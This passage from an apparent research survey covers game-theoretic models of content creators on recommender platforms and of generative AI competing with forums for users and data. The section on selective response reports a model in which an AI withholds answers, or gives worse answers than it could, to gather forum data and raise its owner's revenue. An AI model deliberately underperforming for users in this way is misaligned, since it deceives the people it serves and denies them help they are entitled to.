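Ben-Porat, Lee Cohen and co-authors also study users who leave. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), the platform's recommendations affect how long users stay. Always showing the same kind of content, which is optimal in an ordinary bandit problem, can then lead to regret proportional to T. Gur Keinan and Ben-Porat return to departing users in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025). With Torkan, they also wrote *Bandits with Single-Peaked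 Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered so that each user's liking rises to a favourite and then falls.

### Content as a position in the recommender's space

In these models, creators can leave but cannot change what they offer. Two independent papers from 2022 again let creators choose their content, now represented as an embedding. Many recommenders represent each user and each item by an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. They predict how much a user will like an item from the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

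Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, let each creator choose any vector of length 1 at no cost. A user with vector c sees creator i's item sᵢ with probability

pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨c, sₖ⟩/τ)

where ⟨c, sᵢ⟩ is the inner product and τ is called the temperature. At τ = 0, this is the best-match rule. A higher temperature spreads exposure more evenly, as platforms do when they explore.

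An equilibrium always exists if creators can randomise, but a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, even with two creators and two-dimensional vectors. With two creators, two dimensions, no negative entries and τ = 0, the game is equivalent to Hotelling's line and always has a pure Nash equilibrium. Allowing negative entries or adding a third dimension removes this guarantee.

The temperature also affects what creators make. When it is high, a creator's exposure is roughly a constant plus a multiple of the average user's score for their item, so every creator does best by aiming at the average user, and their content becomes nearly identical. When it is low, creators tend to find niches and defend them. Hron and colleagues computed approximate equilibria using film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM, and found that creators were already clustered at a temperature of τ =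 1, whether there were 10 or 100 of them.

Ben Basat and colleagues' coin toss had the opposite effect, but it applied only to documents of nearly equal quality. A high temperature also gives exposure to poor matches, so a niche creator gains little from suiting their audience. In *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) ran experiments where creators earned more from users who liked their content more. They likewise found that higher temperatures made content more alike and left both users and creators worse off.

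### Genre and costly quality

In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), creators choose the length of their vector, which represents quality, as well as its direction, which represents genre. An item of length q costs q^β to make, where β is at least 1, and a higher β makes costs rise more steeply with quality. The platform uses the best-match rule, and creators earn 1 per user.

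This game never has a pure Nash equilibrium. If two creators tie for a user, either can win that user with a tiny improvement. If there are no ties, a creator who has users can save money by lowering quality slightly without losing any of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study equilibria in which all creators randomise in the same way. By their definition, creators specialise if more than one genre can appear.

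Suppose there are two users with nothing in common, so that their vectors are at right angles. Two separate items, each worth 1 to one user, cost 1 + 1 = 2 to make. A single item worth 1 to both has length √2 and costs 2^(β/2). This is cheaper than two items if β is below 2 and dearer if β is above 2, which is also where specialisation begins. More generally, for two equally large groups whose vectors are at an angle θ, and with length measured in the usual way, creators specialise when β exceeds

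β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

At 60 degrees the threshold is 4, and it grows without limit as the groups' tastes converge. The number of creators makes no difference.

The paper also gives a condition for any set of users. Each item that costs at most 1 has a list of its values to the users, with each value raised to the power β. A single-genre equilibrium exists exactly when no weighted average of these lists has a larger product of entries than the best single list. For the two users at right angles, the best single list has a product of 2^(−β). Averaging the lists for two specialised items gives ½ for each user and a product of ¼, which is larger than 2^(−β) when β exceeds 2.

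Specialisation can also make creators profitable. With a single genre, competition on quality pushes profits to zero. With two creators, two users whose preference vectors are at right angles, and β of at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which each creator expects a profit of 1 − 2/β, or 0.5 when β is 4. The two creators often end up in different genres, so they compete less on quality. Users may get content closer to their tastes but of lower quality, and the paper leaves open whether they gain overall. Profits shrink towards zero as the number of creators grows.

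The platform in this model already knows how good each item is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to a platform that learns from experience while creators produce new content in every round. Under standard learning algorithms with typical settings, creators' effort falls towards zero because the algorithm reacts less and less to each new item, so good work today brings little extra exposure later. Algorithms that punish low quality can sustain effort. Ben-Porat and Torkan's platform does not face this problem because its creators cannot vary their quality.

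### How the models compare

| | What creators choose | What it costs them | Outcome studied | Recommendation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porat's games, 2018 to 2020 | An item or topic from a list, or a point on a line | Nothing | Pure Nash equilibrium | Designed in some papers, analysed in others |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Only whether to stay, by a fixed rule | A threshold of exposure to cover | A stable set of creators | Designed |
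| Hron and colleagues | A direction in the embedding space | Nothing | Pure, randomised and approximate equilibria | Analysed |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Genre and quality | More for higher quality | Randomised equilibrium | Analysed |

The differences matter most for stability. Under the best-match rule, creators always reach a pure Nash equilibrium in the one-topic games of Ben-Porat's 2019 theorem, but the game of Jagadeesan and colleagues has no such equilibrium. Neither of the 2022 models includes differences in skill between creators, which many of Ben-Porat's examples depend on. Both papers mostly take the form of the rule as given, although Hron and colleagues propose testing a rule's effect on creators before a platform adopts it.

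### When users can choose from several items

In *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about relevance-based recommendation. They model a platform that shows each user the K most relevant items, from which the user picks one. They prove that the price of anarchy is at most 1 plus a term of order 1/log K, so it approaches 1 as the list gets longer. In 2018, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz found no upper limit on users' losses under either the best-match rule or the Shapley mediator.

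The two results rest on different assumptions. In the 2018 model, users see at most one item and their satisfaction is fixed, while creators earn the same amount for every display. A creator might therefore prefer an item that 51% of users barely like to one that 49% love. Yao and colleagues instead reward creators according to how much users benefit, which removes that incentive. But rewarding creators this way is not enough by itself, since Ben Basat and colleagues also assumed that creators earn what readers gain and still found a price of anarchy close to 2 when readers see only the top result.

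The other two differences are that users have several items to choose from and that their tastes vary randomly from moment to moment. Welfare in Yao and colleagues' model includes the benefit of finding something that suits the moment. Even K irrelevant items give a user an expected benefit of b log K, where b measures the randomness. Perfect relevance adds at most 1 to this. Whatever creators do, the best possible welfare is therefore at most 1 + 1/(b log K) times the actual welfare.

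For long lists, then, much of the reassurance comes from how choice is valued in the model. When users' tastes are nearly fixed, b is small and this simple calculation is not very informative, so creators' incentives matter more. The theorem also applies to creators who keep changing their content and never reach an equilibrium, provided they use no-regret learning.

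## 2024 to 2026: generative AI as a competitor for users and content

In the models described so far, a platform chooses among items that creators supply. Generative AI lets a platform answer users itself, with a system trained on those creators' work. When the AI answers a question, nobody posts that question on a forum, so using the AI can shrink the supply of new training material. Ben-Porat has studied this conflict since 2024, mostly with Boaz Taitler, also at the Technion. The papers cover when the AI's owner should retrain it, which questions it should answer, and what creators should get in return for their content.

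### A stale model and an emptying forum

In traffic planning, Braess's paradox is that adding a road can make journeys longer. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) examines whether a new AI service can harm its users in a similar way. In each round of the model, users choose between asking the AI and asking a forum such as Stack Overflow. The AI's answers lose value each round until it is trained again, for instance because new programming packages have appeared. The forum becomes more valuable as more people use it. The AI's owner chooses when to train it, while the forum makes no decisions.

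Users split between the two by a softmax rule. If an AI answer was worth A in the last round and the forum was worth F, the share of users who choose the AI in this round is

p = exp(βA) / (exp(βA) + exp(βF))

where β measures how sensitive users are to the difference. At β = 0 they split evenly, and at very high β nearly all choose the better option.

In the paper's main example, β is 1 and everyone starts on the AI. An AI answer is worth 3 just after training and loses half its value each round. The forum is worth 1 − p, so users would get 1 per round if there were no AI. The table follows from these formulas when the AI trains only once:

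| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an AI answer | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Share of users on the AI | 100% | 95% | 81% | 64% | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| Value of the forum | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Average benefit | 3 | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Total benefit so far | 3 | 4.43 | 5.07 | 5.45 | 5.79 | 6.16 | 6.56 |
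| Total with only the forum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

From round 3, users get less value per round than they would without the AI, and after round 6 they are worse off in total. About a third of them keep choosing the AI even when its answers are worth almost nothing. This is because β = 1 makes their choices quite insensitive to value, so part of the harm comes from the model's assumption about how users choose.

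A profit-seeking owner would train the AI more than once in this example. The AI earns 1 per round if it has all the users and costs 0.6 per round to run, so it loses money when its share of users falls below 60%. Over 20 rounds, the owner profits most by training it in rounds 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17. This schedule leaves users better off than they would be with the forum alone, though they would do best if the AI were trained in every round. Taitler and Ben-Porat also prove that, over a long horizon, training at irregular intervals can earn more than training at any fixed interval, though the advantage they prove is only a little over 0.00001 per round.

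A different example, in the paper's appendix, shows the paradox. An AI answer is worth 3.5 when fresh and settles at 0.5, while the forum is worth 0.51 − p. Running the AI costs 0.1 per round, and it always keeps at least 49.7% of users, so it stays profitable without retraining. Each training costs as much as the AI could earn over the whole horizon, so the owner trains once. By the model's formulas, about 66% of users stay with the AI in the long run, and the average benefit falls to about 0.28, compared with 0.51 without the AI. The early gains run out after about 30 rounds.

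The forum's value becomes negative in this example, which the model's definitions rule out. Setting negative values to zero would still leave users with an average benefit of only about 0.31. The extreme training cost is a more serious limitation. The theorem shows that the most profitable schedule can harm users, but not that it usually does.

The mechanism is clearest when users always choose the better option. If everyone has moved to the AI and an empty forum is worth nothing, nobody gains by going back alone, however outdated the AI becomes, so its owner has no reason to retrain it. The price of anarchy here is users' benefit under the retraining schedule that is best for them, divided by their benefit under the most profitable schedule. In this case, it has no upper limit.

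### What a regulator could check

Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest limiting the time between trainings. The regulator in their model knows how users value the AI and the forum, and how sensitive they are, but not how many use each. It can still find the range of possible shares by assuming first that nobody was using the AI when it last trained, then that everybody was. This gives a lower and an upper bound on users' benefit in each later round.

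The regulator adds up these bounds over the longest gap between trainings and compares the totals with what the forum alone would provide. The schedule is certain to benefit users if the lower total is at least as high, and certain to harm them if the upper total falls short.

The first test can be too strict to be useful. In the main example, every schedule fails it, even training in every round. The lower bound for a training round assumes that nobody uses either the AI or the forum, so it counts no benefit. A survey of how many people use the AI would narrow the range. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that errors in the survey estimate shrink from round to round if β times the steepest slope of the forum's value is below 16/7. But when users are very sensitive and the forum's value drops sharply at some point, a small error can determine whether the model predicts that everyone ends up on the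 AI or on the forum.

### Leaving questions to the forum

*Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) models an AI that can decline some questions. The AI now learns from the forum in every round, so its knowledge stays current, but it starts with no data on a new topic. Users post the declined questions on the forum, and the answers become training data. The forum's value doesn't depend on how many people use it.

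In their example, the forum is worth 0.5, β is 10, and the AI's accuracy after D units of forum data is 1 − exp(−0.3D), where one unit is what the forum produces in a round when everyone uses it. If the AI answers everyone from the start, its accuracy in round 5 is about 0.59 and it attracts 71% of users. If it declines every question for the first four rounds, its accuracy in round 5 is about 0.70 and it attracts 88%. Over ten rounds, declining those early questions raises user welfare by about 8% and the AI's revenue by about 5%.

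The increase in revenue depends on how the AI earns money. The example assumes that revenue grows with the square of the AI's share of users, which strongly rewards a large share later. If revenue were proportional to the share, the same four rounds of silence would reduce revenue by about 15%.

The general result requires that accuracy not rise too steeply with data, with a slope of at most 4/β. Declining more questions in one round then gives the AI more data in every later round, and at least as many users. The effect on welfare depends on whether an AI answer is worth more or less than a threshold:

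C ≈ w − 1.28/β

Here w is the value of the forum, so C is about 0.37 in the example. If an AI answer is worth less than C, declining questions helps users immediately because it sends them to a better source. In later rounds, the extra data makes the AI more attractive, which harms users while its answers are worth less than C and helps them once its answers are worth more. A regulator can therefore safely ask for fewer answers in a round when the AI's answers are worth less than C, provided that the AI then answers no questions until its answers are worth more than C.

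The paper counts several kinds of behaviour as declining to answer, including giving a worse answer than the AI could. Users might react very differently to a bad answer than to an honest referral, but the model treats them alike. The model also includes only one AI. If there were several, users might take a declined question to a competitor, and the AI that declined would lose revenue while every AI benefited from any new forum data. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that perhaps no AI would then decline.

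### Paying creators to share

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies a platform whose own AI competes with the creators it hosts. It extends *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) by letting creators choose whether the AI may use their work. YouTube, for example, lets creators opt out of AI training.

Creators choose the quality of their content and how much of it to share. The AI's quality is α times the total quality of shared content, and users divide their attention among creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction ρ of the AI's revenue to the creators who share, in proportion to what they contribute. For a given quality, a creator does best by sharing everything if ρ is above a threshold and nothing if it is below:

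threshold = own quality / (total human quality + α × quality shared by others)

Suppose four creators each have quality 1, α is 0.5, and the platform pays out 30% of the AI's revenue. If nobody shares, each creator gets 25% of the revenue from users. A creator who starts sharing gets 25.6%, because the payment exceeds the revenue they lose to the AI. The other three drop to 22.2% and have even more reason to share. Once all four share, each gets only 19.2%, but anyone who withdrew would get 18.2%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because sharing is best for each creator but leaves them all worse off. Larger creators have higher thresholds, since they lose more of their audience to the AI.

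Paying out all of the AI's revenue would bring each creator back to 25%, but no higher. The basic model assumes that only human content draws users to the platform, so the AI takes a share of existing attention without adding any. This assumption limits how much creators as a group can gain from revenue sharing.

If the platform pays creators all the revenue, the only pure Nash equilibrium is for every creator to share all their content. With enough creators, full sharing can be an equilibrium even when ρ, the share of revenue paid to creators, is very small, at least for the cost functions that Keinan and Ben-Porat analyse in detail. But a small payment reduces the incentive to produce good content. When creators have identical costs, total quality rises with ρ, so the platform has to balance its share of the revenue against total revenue.

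Keinan and Ben-Porat give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal payment, and they simulate markets with randomly drawn production costs. When the AI is stronger, a smaller fraction of the revenue is enough to get all creators to share, but the most profitable fraction is higher. Creators earn more and produce better content when the AI is weak.

### Data deals, teamwork and spillovers

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content firm that decides how much of its data to share with an outside AI company, which can then buy substitutes from experts. Users stay with the firm only if the AI lacks what they need. In one example, all users together are worth 1 and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys the full set and takes every user. If the firm shares 68% of its data, expert data would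 duplicate so much of what the AI company already has that buying it is no longer profitable, and the firm keeps 32% of users.

Sharing its data is worthwhile for the firm even if it has to pay the AI company 0.068 to take it. In the basic model, no positive price for the data makes both sides better off than no sharing. Taitler and colleagues show that a positive price can benefit both sides when expert data is a poorer substitute for the firm's data, which helps explain why real data owners often charge for access.

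*Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies teams rather than platforms. Two workers and a manager share the value of a joint project. In the paper's example, an AI can do a little of the second worker's job, which makes that worker's effort less valuable. The worker stops making an effort, and the project's value falls from 4 to about 3.58. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that an AI whose contribution is arbitrarily small can cut a worker's effort from the maximum to zero.

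AI tools can also make one creator's work useful to others. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026), earlier titled *Contests with Spillovers*, models creators whose effort improves everyone's content. It shows that a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist under either the best-match rule or a rule that divides attention in proportion to quality. The paper's alternative gives each creator a share of attention equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the quality of that creator's content. The remaining attention goes to filler, much as the Shapley mediator sometimes shows nothing.

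A rival's success no longer reduces a creator's share under this rule, so creators gain from each other's effort. Suppose two creators each have a maximum share of 0.5, and full effort costs 0.3. If only one works, that creator reaches quality 0.4 and earns 0.2, less than the cost. If both work, each reaches quality 0.8 and earns 0.4. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to work, and also for neither to work. Ohayon and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium, and they evaluate the rule assuming creators reach it. Choosing the best maximum shares, even approximately, is computationally hard in general.

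### A simulation with real questions

*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) uses real data to test a possible exchange between an AI company and a forum. Each week, the company proposes up to 100 questions that are difficult for its model, and the forum publishes at most 50 of them. The company gets expert answers and the forum gets activity, and neither pays the other.

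Fono and colleagues used about 396,000 questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, between July 2024 and July 2025. They measured a question's value to the forum by its views, and its value to the AI company by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the question's text. They ran the simulation with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A question's value to the forum and its value to the AI company were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064.

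The AI company did best when it also estimated which questions the forum would accept. It then obtained 51 to 63% of the value it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum obtained 58 to 70%. When the company proposed only the hardest questions, it obtained 38 to 50% and the forum 25 to 31%.

The simulation is closer to real forums than the other papers are, but it doesn't show that the exchange would work. The view counts came from questions that people had asked, and forum members might respond differently to questions from an AI company. Fono and colleagues also didn't train a model on the answers to see whether it improved, and a question that is hard to predict may not be useful to learn from.

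### If models go stale more slowly

Fono and colleagues cite two studies showing that forum activity has declined. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that posts on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within months of ChatGPT's release, and Helic and Santos (2025) found that contributions had fallen but that the remaining questions had become harder. This fits the idea that AI takes users away from forums, but fewer posts don't necessarily mean that users are worse off. Some of the missing questions may have been easy ones that an AI answers well, and people can still read the forum's old answers.

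The assumption that an AI's knowledge is out of date is weaker now than it was in 2024. As Ohayon and colleagues point out, an AI can retrieve online content while answering, without first training on it. Licences also give AI companies access to newer material. Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2024, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Reddit. However, search and licences can only supply answers that someone has already written.

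The Braess-type paradox can occur even if AI answers never go stale. Suppose the forum from the main example is worth 1 when everyone uses it, and AI answers are always worth 1.1. By the model's formulas, about 69% of users end up using the AI, and the forum's value drops to 0.31. The average benefit is then about 0.85, lower than without the AI, even though the AI is better than the forum ever was. The harm disappears once AI answers are worth about 1.27. Whether the AI causes harm depends on how much better it is than a busy forum and how much value the forum loses when people leave.

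In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), heavy use can also backfire because the AI itself gets worse as more people rely on it. The paper also models tasks that people would rarely do without AI, such as routine summaries of recorded conversations.

The case for selective response assumes that the AI starts with no knowledge of a new topic, though it doesn't depend on the AI's knowledge being out of date. An AI that can search might find documentation and start with an accuracy of 0.5, the same as the forum in the example. If forum data closed the remaining gap at the same rate as before, withholding answers for four rounds would still raise user welfare by about 13%, but it would reduce the AI's revenue by about a quarter. The owner would then have little reason to withhold answers voluntarily.

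The results on paying creators and on data deals don't involve change over time, so they still hold if generative AI goes out of date more slowly. Search also strengthens the case for studying spillovers, because one creator's new work can help others as soon as it is online.
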